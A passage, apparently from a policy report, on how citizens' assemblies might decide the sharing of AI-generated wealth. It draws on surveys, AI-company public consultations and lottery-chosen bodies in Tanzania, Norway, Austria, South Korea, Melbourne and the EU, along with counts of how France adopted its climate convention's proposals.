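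Deliberation could help if it led members to stop asking what their own group would get and ask instead how far payments should depend on need. They could then place the options on a line from equal cheques for everyone to help for only the poorest. The New Haven result suggests that organisers should offer options of this kind.

This may not work well for AI gains. List and colleagues found no overall improvement on the three issues that had already received wide public attention, such as the future of the British monarchy, and on those issues the participants who ended up knowing least became less orderly. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) reports computer simulations in which discussion among people strongly biased towards their own opinions tended to create cycles. Ingham (2013) sees neither good theory nor solid evidence that deliberation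 prevents cycles. AI wealth has had plenty of publicity in 2026, and members with jobs at risk may be very attached to their opinions.

### Two questions about the same money

In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs public consultations on AI, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how they would share AI wealth. It worked with the Windfall Trust, another non-profit. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports two results that seem to contradict each other:

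| Question | Public services | Direct cash |
|---|---|---|
| What would you want for your community if AI automates many jobs? | 57% | 10% |
| How should a global AI fund deliver its resources? | 9% (includes government grants) | 67% |

If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% of respondents must have chosen services in the first and cash in the second (57 + 67 − 100).

The Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to deliver them. This fits some of its other results. More respondents distrusted their government to do what is right (56%) than trusted it (27%), and corruption was the most common worry about an AI wealth fund. But there are simpler explanations. A global fund can send cash to people in 64 countries much more easily than it can run their hospitals, so someone who trusts their government completely could still give both answers. The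 wording also differed, since the first question offered "free" services, while the second apparently offered "better" ones in the same option as government grants.

The Project has published its data, so researchers could check whether most people who switched from services to cash distrust their government. A better test would be a new survey that changed one thing at a time, for instance by asking half the respondents about a national fund and half about a global one.

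An organiser who wanted an assembly to recommend services could ask the first question, and one who wanted cash could ask the second. Both questions are reasonable, so an oversight board might approve either. The reason given for sharing the money could also tilt the result. Among respondents, 46% thought people should share AI's benefits because AI is built on shared human knowledge, while 32% saw the sharing as compensation for lost jobs. A briefing could tilt members towards equal payments or compensation just by which of these reasons it gave first.

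These percentages are not a reliable measure of world opinion. The Project recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and 67% of them were under 35. They were also more urban and more used to technology than most people, and they averaged only about 16 per country. The Project says the poll was not nationally representative. But who took part doesn't explain the gap between the two answers, since both came from the same sample.

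### Public input that AI companies paid for

AI companies have already paid for several consultations of this sort. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people to judge chatbot answers to sensitive requests, compared their views with its rules for its models, and changed some of the rules. OpenAI supplied the requests and decided which changes to accept.

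Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran a similar exercise in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans, who voted on principles for a chatbot and could add their own. The organisers wrote the first principles and merged similar ones at the end. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, which overlapped by about half with the principles it already used. It later gave its commercial models one principle from the exercise, about accessibility for people with disabilities.

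Meta's version was closest to a mini-public. In 2023 the company worked with Stanford University on a deliberative poll of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about how chatbots should behave. Meta chose the subject and did not commit to following the results.

The participants could influence the companies' products at least a little, and in the Anthropic exercise they could also add new ideas to the agenda. But all three companies asked how a chatbot should talk, not who should own the company or how much of its profit the public should get. The exercises are therefore weak evidence of how a company would treat an assembly whose recommendations could cost it billions of dollars.

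An assembly can accept outside money without giving the funders control. Charitable foundations paid part of the cost of Climate Assembly UK, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reported that they had no say in how it ran or what it covered. The article disclosed that one of these foundations also funds Carbon Brief. If AI companies help pay for an assembly on AI gains, they should give the money to a public body before anyone writes the remit, and should have no right to take it back.

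AI companies could also influence members through their products, because many members will ask a chatbot to explain what they heard between assembly weekends. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The results for hidden persuasion are more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Among 3,160 people, eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A one-point shift would rarely change an assembly's decision, but a 21-point shift would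 raise support for a levy from 40% to 61%. Assembly members also hear opposing witnesses and discuss what they hear, so the effect on them might be smaller. The precautions for an AI mediator would help here too, and organisers could ask members to bring any striking claim back to the group for the witnesses to answer.

### Safeguards

The French convention had three guarantors who were responsible for ensuring the process was impartial and who reported after every session. But one of them gave members an opinion on some of the measures, and a co-chair of the governance committee spoke to members as an expert. Overseers should be separate from the people who design the assembly, and they should be able to correct a misleading briefing before the vote, because a report afterwards comes too late to affect it.

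*Citizen's Climate Convention* (2020) comes from Terra Nova, a French think tank whose director co-chaired the convention's governance committee. It accepts that experts may come to dominate the citizens, and calls for a law setting out general principles for future conventions. Such a law would prevent a government from inventing new rules for each assembly to get the answer it wanted.

Witness panels should be balanced, but someone has to decide what counts as balance. A panel with one witness for Sanders's 50% stake and one for OpenAI's 5% would look fair but leave out everyone who prefers a tax to public ownership and everyone who thinks the government should take nothing. Each of those camps should be able to choose its own witness, as the two sides did in South Korea's reactor poll, and assembly members should be able to call more witnesses.

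Elstub and colleagues would also give members some control of the remit. The commissioning body would set a broad subject, and members would decide which parts to work on after an introductory weekend. Climate Assembly UK did this on a small scale when it added a session on recovery from the pandemic at members' suggestion. In the Irish assemblies, a group of members advised on the programme and the witnesses. Members might take a long time to choose, or choose something the government will ignore. Because of what happened to the carbon tax in France, any decision to drop a subject should require a secret ballot of all members.

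Letting members amend proposals would weaken an organiser who wants to offer a single take-it-or-leave-it levy. If the organiser proposes 19%, somebody can propose 10% instead, and a majority will prefer it. But the same freedom is dangerous when members divide money among groups, because there is always another amendment that a majority would support. An assembly on AI gains should therefore use different rules for the two decisions. Members could freely amend the size of the levy. They could decide the division by ranking a short list of complete plans, including some they had written themselves, under a tie-breaking rule that the organisers published before the first meeting.

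## Lottery-chosen citizens who decided about windfalls, pensions and budgets

No citizens' assembly has yet had to divide AI gains, so the closest evidence comes from six lottery-chosen groups that dealt with other large sums. The groups in Tanzania, Norway and Austria discussed windfalls: gas revenue, an oil fund and an inheritance. The groups in South Korea, Melbourne and the European Union discussed pensions and budgets that their members help to pay for.

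### Gas revenue in Tanzania

In 2010 Tanzania discovered natural gas off its southern coast. Later estimates valued the gas at about 15 times the country's GDP. Finds like this often leave poor countries with more corruption and slower growth, which economists call the resource curse. Some experts therefore advise governments to keep the money out of voters' reach, because they expect voters to demand quick spending.

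In 2015 researchers tested how voters would want to use the money once they had studied the question. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, describe a deliberative poll that was also a randomised experiment. The team interviewed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban blocks, and chance decided what happened to each of them next:

| Group | People | What they received |
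|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | 401 invited, 370 came | A 30-minute video, then two days of discussion in Dar es Salaam |
| Information only | 301 | The video |
| Neighbours | About 300 | Nothing, but they lived near people in the first two groups |
| Controls | About 1,000 | Nothing |

The participants in Dar es Salaam talked in groups of about 15 and questioned experts between discussions. Everyone in the study had received a free mobile phone, and some weeks later the team called them and reached 93%. It then estimated the effects with this equation:

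later answer = a + b × first answer + d × deliberation + v × video only + n × neighbour + error

The last three variables equal 1 for people in that group and 0 for everyone else, so d is the effect of being invited to deliberate, compared with the controls. The researchers measured opinions in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. Deliberation reduced support for cash payments by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. It raised support for exporting the gas by 0.27 and knowledge by 0.33. The video alone raised knowledge by 0.13 and changed no opinions, so discussion and the chance to question experts seem to have mattered more than facts.

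The answers to single questions are easier to interpret. The supplement to the later journal article, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2022), in *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse*, gives the averages for each group. Here they are on a scale from 0 (against) to 10 (in favour), with 5 as the midpoint:

| Proposal | Deliberation group, before and after | Controls, before and after | Effect of deliberation |
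|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the gas rather than use it for cheap energy | 5.9 → 8.0 | 6.0 → 7.0 | +1.2 |
| Save the money rather than spend it now | 4.3 → 2.8 | 4.0 → 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Put strict limits on yearly spending, like Norway | 5.9 → 6.2 | 6.1 → 5.8 | +0.5 |
| Give some cash to households | 5.6 → 5.3 | 5.9 → 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Let independent international experts manage most of the money | 4.4 → 6.3 | 4.3 → 5.6 | +0.7 |

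The last column is the change in the deliberation group minus the change in the control group, apart from rounding. The effects on selling gas and on cash are statistically clear. The effect on international oversight is weaker, and the other two could be due to chance.

The published accounts differ on how deliberation affected people's views about saving. Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues concluded in the project's official evaluation, *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* (2018), that deliberation "did not alter" people's strong preference for spending. Sandefur and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the 2022 article that deliberation "reinforced" it.

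The evaluation is right. People who deliberated became more supportive of spending, but so did the controls, by almost exactly the same amount. Something other than deliberation must have changed both groups' answers, perhaps the news or the switch from face-to-face interviews to phone calls. Across all the questions about saving combined, the researchers estimated the effect of deliberation at −0.105 standard deviations in 2018 and −0.036 in 2020, and neither figure is reliably different from zero. "Reinforced" is true only in the sense that participants held the view more strongly afterwards, and they would probably have done so without deliberating.

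On average, Tanzanians preferred spending the money to saving it, but they also leaned towards strict yearly limits. An assembly on an AI wealth fund could easily express both preferences, and someone would then have to decide which one to follow.

The result on fuel subsidies also depends on the wording. IGC's *Can deliberative democracy cure Tanzania's resource curse?*, a post from one of the project's funders, reports that a strong majority of the whole sample said yes when asked whether the gas should make fuel and electricity cheaper. When the question mentioned that selling the gas would raise money for other purposes, a majority preferred to sell. Deliberation strengthened that preference but had no clear effect on answers to the first question, and people who had deliberated still favoured cheaper fuel when asked it.

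The fall in support for cash is the finding most relevant to an AI dividend. Both main opposition parties in Tanzania wanted some form of payment, and Center for Global Development's *Tanzania Poll Results* put the expected government revenue at $15 to about $75 per person, in a country where three-quarters of people lived on less than $2 a day. After two days of discussion, participants were roughly neutral about giving some cash to every household. They still leaned towards paying households with children or elderly people, but support fell from 7.4 to 6.1. This result and the American participants' turn against a bond for newborns suggest that cash payments tend to lose support when people discuss the alternatives.

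The researchers looked for undue influence and found none, although some of the results could also suggest that poorer participants adopted the views of the educated people around them. Wealthier Tanzanians disliked cash payments from the start, and support fell more among poorer participants, though the evidence for that difference is weak. But people whose groups contained more supporters of a policy, or richer people with strong views on it, did not move towards those views, and the views of the randomly assigned facilitators made no difference.

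But the test of the facilitators can only detect differences between them. Birdsall and colleagues found that the facilitators were far more opposed to cash payments than the public was, by about 1.6 standard deviations. If nearly all of them subtly discouraged the idea in the same way, every group would have shifted, and comparing the groups would not have revealed it. The facilitators were told to keep their opinions to themselves, and they may well have done so. Still, an assembly on AI gains should survey its facilitators beforehand and avoid hiring only people who agree with one another.

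The poll had no authority over the revenue, and little revenue has come in. Eleven years after the deliberation, the main windfall that the participants discussed has not arrived. *LNG project inches closer to implementation* (Giliard, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the government and investors had finished negotiating tax and revenue sharing for the $42 billion export project. In November, the project was still only a proposal, according to *Govt advances 110tri/- LNG investment ambition* (Giliard, 2026).

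### Norway's Oil Fund

Norway has the opposite problem, since it already has its windfall. The Oil Fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, invests the state's oil and gas income abroad. It was worth $1.8 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 for each of Norway's 5.5 million people. Under a fiscal rule, governments may spend about 3% of the fund's value a year over time, which is its expected return after inflation. At the 2025 value, that is about $54 billion a year.

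Seven Norwegian charities and campaign groups, including Save the Children and WWF, set up an assembly on how to use the country's wealth. The organisers sent 40,000 invitations by text message and the state's digital post, according to the members' final report, Future Assembly's *The Citizens Assembly for Norways Future* (2025). Of those invited, 3,785 people (9.5%) volunteered, and the organisers drew 66 members matched on sex, age, region, education and vote at the last election. They gave 19 of the 66 seats to people aged 16 to 24, who were also supposed to represent younger children. People designing an AI fund meant to last for decades could copy this unusual way of including future generations.

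Ten members dropped out after the first meeting, mostly because of work or health, and the other 56 stayed to the end. Pope (2025), in *Norway's citizens want to share their fortune with future generations*, notes that the first meeting was online and that nobody left after the second, which was in person. The organisers wanted more in-person meetings, but their €430,000 budget covered only two out of eight. Members spent 52.5 hours in meetings over four months.

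A proposal needed more than 75% support to become a recommendation, and 19 succeeded. On the fund itself, members asked parliament to:

- earmark the money it withdraws each year for purposes such as education, health, infrastructure and research
- set aside "a specific percentage" of the fund for investments in developing countries, accepting higher risk and lower returns
- write clearer rules for using the fund in a crisis
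- move faster towards a target of 2% of investments in renewable energy.

Other recommendations called for stronger defence, better civic education, an independent commissioner for future generations and more citizens' assemblies, which 89% supported. Six more proposals got between 50% and 75% support. One would have lowered the return the fund requires from sustainable investments in general, so members were more willing to give up income for developing countries than for green investment everywhere.

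The threshold also led members to change the wording of at least one recommendation. A call for a "drastic increase" in spending on renewable energy and sustainable innovation fell short with 70.2% support. The members removed "drastic" and the proposal passed. A government can satisfy the final version with a very small increase, which is probably not what most of the 70.2% wanted.

The 2% target for renewable energy is the only recommendation that specifies how much money should go where. Jonas Krogh, a member, told Pope that most of them had arrived expecting to decide exactly how to spend the fund. Over time they came to think that their individual passions mattered less than their shared wish to keep the money for future generations. "We are not experts and we can leave these details to others," he said.

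The design pushed members the same way. The organisers asked them which values should guide Norway, which of the world's problems it should help solve and how it should use the fund, all within eight meetings. Members had no fixed sum to divide, and a vague proposal had a better chance of reaching 75%. Their report listed questions they could not settle in the time they had, such as whether the fund should seek the highest possible return or a better world.

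This was the central question about the fund. If Norway put 5% of the fund, or $90 billion, into projects in developing countries, and these earned one percentage point less a year than its other investments, the cost would be $900 million a year, or about $160 per Norwegian. Economists can argue about whether the loss would be one point or three, but members were capable of deciding whether $160 was a reasonable price. They left the percentage blank, so the decision fell to the politicians.

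The politicians have not changed course. The government had promised nothing, although the climate minister told the national broadcaster that the assembly was "exciting". Reuters' *How should Norway spend its cash?* (2025) covered the call for lower-return investments internationally. But the finance committee of Norway's parliament, Stortinget, restated the aim of the highest possible return at acceptable risk in its yearly report on the fund, *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Statens pensjonsfond 2025* (2025).

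It did so again the next year in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Statens pensjonsfond 2026* (2026). Every party on the committee except the Socialist Left, Red and Green parties agreed that non-financial limits on the fund's investments would worsen the balance between return and risk. The majority included the Centre Party, one of whose local candidates had publicly backed the assembly before the 2025 election.

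Parliament asked for a review of the fund's ethical rules in November 2025, and the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) announced a committee to carry it out by October 2026. The assembly should not be credited with this, because the ministry attributed the review to the need to balance the fund's principles, and the dispute behind it was about which companies the fund should sell.

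The seven organisations that commissioned the assembly had promised to respond to its recommendations within a month and to assess their effects after 12 months. One of them, Framtiden i våre hender, an environmental group that campaigns against overconsumption, listed its priorities in *Lytt til folkepanelene* (2025), starting with the recommendation that Norwegians consume less. The 12-month assessment was due in spring 2026. *The Norwegian Future Panel* (Ohren, 2026), a case description published that July by one of the assembly's advisers, mentions no assessment and lists no outcome except the recommendations. The organisations may have written an assessment, but it has had little visible effect.

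### An Austrian heiress gives up control

Only one of the six groups had full power over its money, and it had the least to distribute. Marlene Engelhorn, a descendant of the founder of the chemical company BASF, inherited a fortune from her grandmother in 2022. Austria has had no inheritance tax since 2008, and Engelhorn, who campaigns for taxes on wealth, objected that she had neither earned the money nor paid tax on it. In January 2024 she announced that 50 randomly chosen residents would decide what to do with €25 million of it, most of her wealth.

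The organisers sent 10,000 invitations and used quotas to select the members, who met in Salzburg over six weekends between March and June. Each member received €1,200 per weekend, several times what Climate Assembly UK paid. The rules prevented members from giving Engelhorn's money to themselves, their relatives, profit-making businesses or groups opposed to the constitution. Engelhorn had no veto, but the money would go back to her if the members failed to reach a widely supported decision.

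They heard from experts on how wealth is distributed in Austria, then worked on themes such as poverty, housing, health, integration and the environment, and chose organisations in each, 77 in total. The grants ranged from about €40,000 to about €1.6 million and averaged about €325,000. The largest went to the Austrian nature conservation association Naturschutzbund.

A list of 77 organisations may reflect the variety of needs that members found. A group that avoids saying no would also be expected to produce a long list, because it lets more members see their favourite cause funded. Even so, these members got much further than the Norwegians. They had a fixed sum and a deadline, and they knew the money would go back to its owner if they failed, so they had to decide how much each organisation would get.

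Engelhorn could easily give 50 strangers binding power over the money because it belonged to her and she could legally have given it to anyone. Nobody else lost anything they had a right to, so nobody else had to consent, and a critic of the members' choices had no more grounds for complaint than a critic of any other donor. The members' authority over the money came entirely from her, not from the lottery.

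An AI company could do the same with its own money, if its shareholders agreed. OpenAI, for example, could give 1% of its shares to a trust and let an assembly decide how to spend the income. But the case doesn't support letting an assembly take shares from a company that objects. A voluntary transfer to the federal government would also be different, because the shares would then be public property and elected politicians would normally control their use.

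### South Korea's pensions

In 2024, a committee of South Korea's National Assembly asked 500 citizens, chosen at random and balanced by age, sex, region and opinion, what to do about the national pension. The question required them to think about their own wages and retirement. Workers and employers together paid 9% of wages into the pension fund, which the government expected to run out around 2055. The target pension for someone who contributed for 40 years was due to fall to 40% of average lifetime earnings.

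Before they met, a separate group of 36 people representing employers, workers, pensioners and others had narrowed the choice to two plans:

| | Bigger pensions | Smaller deficits |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 13% of wages | 12% of wages |
| Target pension | 50% of earnings | 40% of earnings |
| Fund runs out | 2061 | 2062 |
| Share of members in favour, first survey | 36.9% | 44.8% |
| Share in favour, final survey | 56.0% | 42.6% |

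The 492 members who finished the process met on four days in April, and a national broadcaster televised the sessions. Support for bigger pensions rose by 19 percentage points and overtook the alternative. Members who chose this plan were also voting for higher contributions. For a worker who earns 3 million won a month, the combined contribution would rise from 270,000 won to 390,000, with the employer paying half.

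The members were also voting for younger people to pay. About two-thirds of those in their forties and fifties backed bigger pensions. They would pay the higher contribution for only 10 or 20 more years, although they would also earn the higher pension only for those years. A small majority of members in their twenties backed bigger pensions too, so self-interest alone doesn't fully explain the vote. But children and people not yet born would pay the most, and they had no vote.

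The date on which the fund runs out was a poor guide to this cost, because it differs by only one year between the two plans and makes bigger pensions look almost free. According to official projections, bigger pensions would add about 700 trillion won to the system's total deficit by 2093, while the other plan would reduce it by almost 2,000 trillion. Critics complained that the teaching material left these totals out. Such long forecasts are unreliable, but members needed some measure of what happened after 2062 to choose between the plans. An assembly that sets the payout rate of an AI fund would also need a long-term measure, because a high payout looks harmless until the shares run out.

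Parliament followed the vote only in part. The parties agreed on a 13% contribution but argued about the pension until the parliamentary term ended in May 2024. In March 2025 the new parliament passed a law that raises the contribution to 13% in steps by 2033 and sets the target pension at 43%. Legislators accepted the full increase in contributions but less than a third of the increase in pensions. The members had never considered this combination, because the 36 representatives had not offered it. So they did not approve the law, but they had shown politicians that an informed group of ordinary people would support higher contributions, at least in return for higher pensions.

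### The budgets of Melbourne and the European Union

In 2014 the City of Melbourne asked a People's Panel of 43 residents and business owners to advise on its first ten-year financial plan, which covered about A$5 billion of spending. The council expected its costs to grow faster than its income. Panel members could see the council's financial records, question its managers, and recommend tax rises, borrowing, cuts or property sales.

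The panel used all of these. It recommended selling property the city did not need, cutting back on new building works, charging developers more and spending more to prepare for climate change. It also recommended raising rates, the local property tax, by up to 2.5 percentage points more than inflation every year for ten years. If inflation were 2.5%, a household's A$1,000 bill could rise to about A$1,630 after ten years, compared with A$1,280 if rates only kept up with prices. Many members would have had to pay the increase themselves.

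The council adopted most of the panel's ideas in its 2015 plan. A year later the state of Victoria capped yearly rate rises for all its councils, initially at 2.5%, so the council would have needed special permission for the kind of increase the panel had recommended. The panel had chosen responsibly, but the state could still restrict what the council did. A national assembly on AI gains could face similar limits if its recommendations conflicted with a trade agreement or a tax treaty.

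The European Commission's 2025 panel discussed a far larger budget and had a much looser task. Over three weekends between March and May, 150 randomly chosen people from all 27 member states met to advise on priorities for the EU's next long-term budget, and they made 22 recommendations. In July the Commission proposed spending almost €2 trillion between 2028 and 2034, roughly €635 a year for each person in the EU.

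Members did not have to set that total, decide which countries would pay, or say what to cut to fund their priorities, so it is hard to tell whether they influenced the proposal. A commissioner who wanted to spend more on energy, for example, could cite the panel's support whether it had changed her mind or she had planned the increase all along. The budget also needs the unanimous agreement of national governments and the consent of the European Parliament, so the Commission could not have guaranteed the result even if it had adopted every recommendation.

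### What the six groups could decide

| | Sum | Authority | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, 370 people | Gas revenue, perhaps $15 to $75 per person | None (research) | Give opinions on selling, saving, cash and oversight | Less support for cash, no effect on saving |
| Norway, 56 | Fund of $1.8 trillion | Advice to seven private organisations | Set values and priorities | 19 recommendations; the fund's financial aim is unchanged |
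| Austria, 50 | €25 million | Full | Give the money away | 77 recipients |
| South Korea, 492 | Pension fund of about 1,000 trillion won | Advice to parliament | Choose between two plans | 56% for bigger pensions; parliament took the contribution rate but not the pension |
| Melbourne, 43 | A$5 billion over ten years | Advice to the city council | Balance a budget | Council adopted most recommendations |
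| European Union, 150 | Almost €2 trillion over seven years | Advice to the Commission | Set spending priorities | 22 recommendations; influence unclear |

Only the Austrian group, which had the smallest sum to distribute, had full authority. No government in these cases let a lottery-chosen group make the final decision about public money. The Sanders bill would pay out $350 billion each year, more than ten thousand times what the Austrians gave away.

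The Melbourne panel had to balance a set of accounts, and it recommended a tax rise and gave a figure. The Norwegian assembly was similar in size and also dealt with public money, but it was given a broad question about values and recommended "a specific percentage" without naming it. The amount of money had little to do with how specific the recommendations were. The comparison strengthens the case for giving an assembly on AI gains a budget to complete.

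The cases are also somewhat reassuring for people who fear that ordinary citizens will vote themselves free money. Tanzanians became less keen on cash, Norwegians accepted lower returns to help people abroad, and the members in Melbourne and South Korea supported higher charges on themselves. But the record on saving for the future is mixed. The Tanzanians wanted to spend, and the Koreans chose the plan that would leave larger deficits to their grandchildren. Norwegians, who have lived with a successful fund for a generation, were the most protective of future generations, though this may have more to do with Norway than with assemblies.

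### Where the comparison with AI gains fails

Oil and gas funds are the usual model for an AI wealth fund, and Alaska's dividend for the payments, but an AI fund would differ from them in four important ways.

**Nobody knows how large the gains from AI will be.** Tanzania faced this problem on a smaller scale with its gas, where forecasts differed fivefold and the project has still not started. But geologists can at least measure how much gas is in a field. AI profits depend on future inventions, competition and regulation, and could be enormous or close to zero.

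Norway avoids most of this uncertainty because it spends from money it has already collected and spread across thousands of companies, whereas an AI fund on the Sanders model would hold shares in a single industry. Even so, members from four parties expressed concern in the finance committee's 2026 report that ten big technology companies account for so much of the Oil Fund's income. Norway already receives some AI gains as an ordinary shareholder, and it would lose that income if the gains disappeared.

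Conservative members of the same committee suggested studying a rule that would base withdrawals on the fund's average value over the previous five years. Suppose an AI fund is worth $7 trillion for four years and then falls to $3.5 trillion in the fifth:

| Rule | Payout after the fall | Share of the remaining fund |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of current value | $175 billion | 5% |
| 5% of five-year average ($6.3 trillion) | $315 billion | 9% |

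The average protects households from a sudden cut, but it drains the fund quickly if prices do not recover. Assembly members could reasonably choose either rule, but they could not choose well if their briefing presented the fund's value as known.

**AI companies have private owners.** Their shares belong to founders, employees and investors, including pension funds. Norway and Tanzania treat petroleum in the ground as public property, and companies need the state's permission to extract it, so a government that takes a large share can say it is charging for something the public already owned. None of the six groups had to take property from an owner who wanted to keep it.

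Senator Sanders tries to close this gap by arguing that AI companies trained their models on the public's work, which would make human knowledge the equivalent of the oil field. The argument works only in part, because training a model on a book doesn't use up the book the way selling oil depletes a field. Much of the value also comes from chips, electricity and engineers that the companies paid for. An assembly could still conclude that the public is owed a share, but it would have to argue for that claim, whereas the Norwegian members could assume the fund was theirs.

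An AI company that faces a heavy levy could shift its profits, new data centres or headquarters to another country. If a government doubles a tax rate from 10% to 20%, it raises more money only if the taxable amount falls by less than half. Norway taxes petroleum profits at 78%, but its oil fields can't be moved abroad. The members in Melbourne could largely ignore this problem because council rates are charged on property, which can't be moved either.

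The difference between gas and AI is one of degree. Gas fields cannot move, but the companies that develop them can invest elsewhere, which is one reason Tanzania's government spent so many years negotiating. An AI company can move its profits more easily than its sales to American customers, so a tax on those sales would be harder to avoid. A one-time tax paid in shares is harder to avoid by relocating if companies don't expect it, but later founders would know about it and might start their companies abroad. An assembly would therefore need to choose the size and type of a levy together.

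**Foreigners have a claim.** A gas field lies within one country's borders or waters, and other countries mostly accept that its revenue belongs to that country. AI companies trained their models on work from all over the world, and they sell to customers in many countries and may replace workers there. But if the $350 billion were split among the world's 8.2 billion people instead of only people in America, each person would get about $43 instead of about $1,023.

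The Norwegian assembly did consider people abroad. It heard from women farmers in Zambia through one of the charities that commissioned it, and members then recommended investing more in developing countries. But the farmers had no vote, and the assembly's question was already about how Norway's wealth could benefit the world. The EU panel shows that people from 27 countries can deliberate together, though they had a shared budget and shared institutions to advise. No comparable body exists for AI wealth. An American assembly should invite witnesses from Kenya or India, but every member voting between $1,023 and $43 would stand to lose the difference.

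## What governments do with the recommendations

Apart from the Austrian group, none of these bodies could carry out its own recommendations. Uptake, the extent to which governments turn an assembly's recommendations into decisions, is hard to measure. People who counted how many of the recommendations from the French climate convention of 2019–20 became policy got answers ranging from 10% to 50%.

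### Adopted, diluted or already planned

The French convention wanted to end domestic flights by 2025 wherever a train made the trip in under four hours. The law that followed set the limit at two and a half hours. Foulon and Delage, in *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, counted only five affected routes, none of them profitable for Air France, and in the end three lost their flights. Air France had already dropped those three in 2020 to meet a condition the government put on a pandemic loan before the convention delivered its proposals. A researcher could therefore defend recording the flight ban as adopted, as diluted or as something the government was doing anyway.

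Governments also take credit for policies that only share a recommendation's general aim. The convention asked the state to promote compostable packaging made from plants. According to *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, a list by the campaign network Réseau Action Climat, the government counted this as at least partly done. The government's evidence included €80 million to help towns meet food-waste obligations that were due to start in 2023 anyway.

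Even a recommendation that a government adopts word for word may have changed nothing. In 2020 the political scientists Julien Vrydagh and Didier Caluwaerts proposed a method that checks what policymakers wanted before a mini-public met, as well as what they did afterwards. Suppose an assembly on AI gains makes 20 recommendations and the government adopts 12, of which nine were in its election manifesto. The government has adopted 60% of the recommendations, but at most three of them, or 15% of the list, can have originated with the assembly. The assembly may still have helped with the other nine, since governments abandon many manifesto promises and an assembly's support can make a plan harder to drop. Nobody can observe what the government would have done without the assembly, so any estimate of its influence involves some guesswork.

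### Rival counts of the same 149 proposals

President Macron rejected three of the 149 proposals despite his "without filter" promise. He accepted the rest, which his government spread across a climate bill, the budget, a pandemic recovery plan and decrees. In February 2021 the government said it had implemented 75 and was working on 71, Modern Ghana reported.

Others disagreed. Foulon and Delage, writing for a climate consultancy, compared the proposals with the bill as it stood in May 2021. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) counted both the bill and the government's direct orders. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) looked at the longer-term results.

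| Count | Adopted as written | Partly adopted, modified or in progress | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, February 2021 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Foulon and Delage, May 2021 | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Two independent counts from 2021 found that the government adopted about 15 and 18 proposals unchanged. They differ on roughly 50 others, which Foulon and Delage treated as partly adopted and Courant treated as rejected. The share of proposals adopted at least in part is 83% by Foulon and Delage's count and 47% by Courant's.

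Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the government adopted the convention's housing proposal. The convention wanted to make owners renovate all badly insulated homes, including those they lived in, but the bill covered only rented ones, from 2028. Barbara Pompili, the environment minister, told a parliamentary committee that the bill would affect nearly two million homes, and that an obligation would achieve nothing unless people were able to comply with it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 9*, 2021). One researcher might call this partial adoption, while another might say the government had refused the main point, which was to cover everyone. Similarly, the convention wanted to make "ecocide", the severe destruction of nature, a crime, but Natura Sciences reported that the government created only a lesser offence.

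The number of proposals counted as adopted also depends on when the count is made. Courant wrote in 2021 that the climate bill left out the convention's proposed tax on cars weighing more than 1,400 kg. A weaker version was already in the budget, and from 2022 buyers paid €10 for each kilogram above 1,800. The tax on a 1,900 kg car was therefore €1,000, compared with €5,000 if the same rate had applied from 1,400 kg. In 2024 the government lowered the threshold to 1,600 kg and raised the rate above 1,800 kg to €15, which increased the tax on that car to about €3,500. Delays like this may help explain why Averchenkova and colleagues found more full adoptions than were counted in 2021, although they may also have used a looser definition. Their study was commissioned by the European Climate Foundation, whose head at the time, Laurence Tubiana, had co-chaired the convention's governance committee.

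It is also unclear how many of the ideas were the convention's own. IDDRI, a French think tank, observed that members started by finding out which measures were already under debate, and often asked why nobody had carried out the most ambitious ones. Averchenkova and colleagues found that some of the 149 recommendations had not been part of the established debate.

None of these counts weights proposals by importance. A government could adopt 100 minor proposals, reject the 49 that mattered and report an uptake of 67%. The convention was asked to find ways to cut emissions by 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, and the government's own study of its bill estimated that the measures would get France between half and two-thirds of the way. Members seem to have judged the response by this standard. In February 2021 they met again and rated the government's follow-up 3.3 out of 10 on average, and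 2.5 for whether it would meet the target fairly. They still gave citizens' assemblies in general 7.6 for their potential to improve democracy.

An assembly on AI gains could attach a test to each recommendation, which would prevent some arguments over whether the government has carried it out. "A levy of at least 3% of AI revenue, in force by 2029" is easy to check, whereas a government could claim to have met "AI companies should contribute more" by closing one small loophole.

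### Which proposals governments adopt

The most systematic evidence comes from Spanish local government. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2017) randomly selected up to 20 proposals from each of 39 consultations, participatory budgets, planning exercises and advisory councils that ran between 2007 and 2011. In 2014 they traced what had happened to each proposal through official records, press reports and 162 interviews. They dropped 40 proposals because key informants contradicted each other. Councils had fully implemented 35% of the remaining 571, and the rest were divided about evenly between partial implementation and rejection.

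They then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a proposal affected its chances while holding the others constant:

| Feature | Chance of full implementation with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
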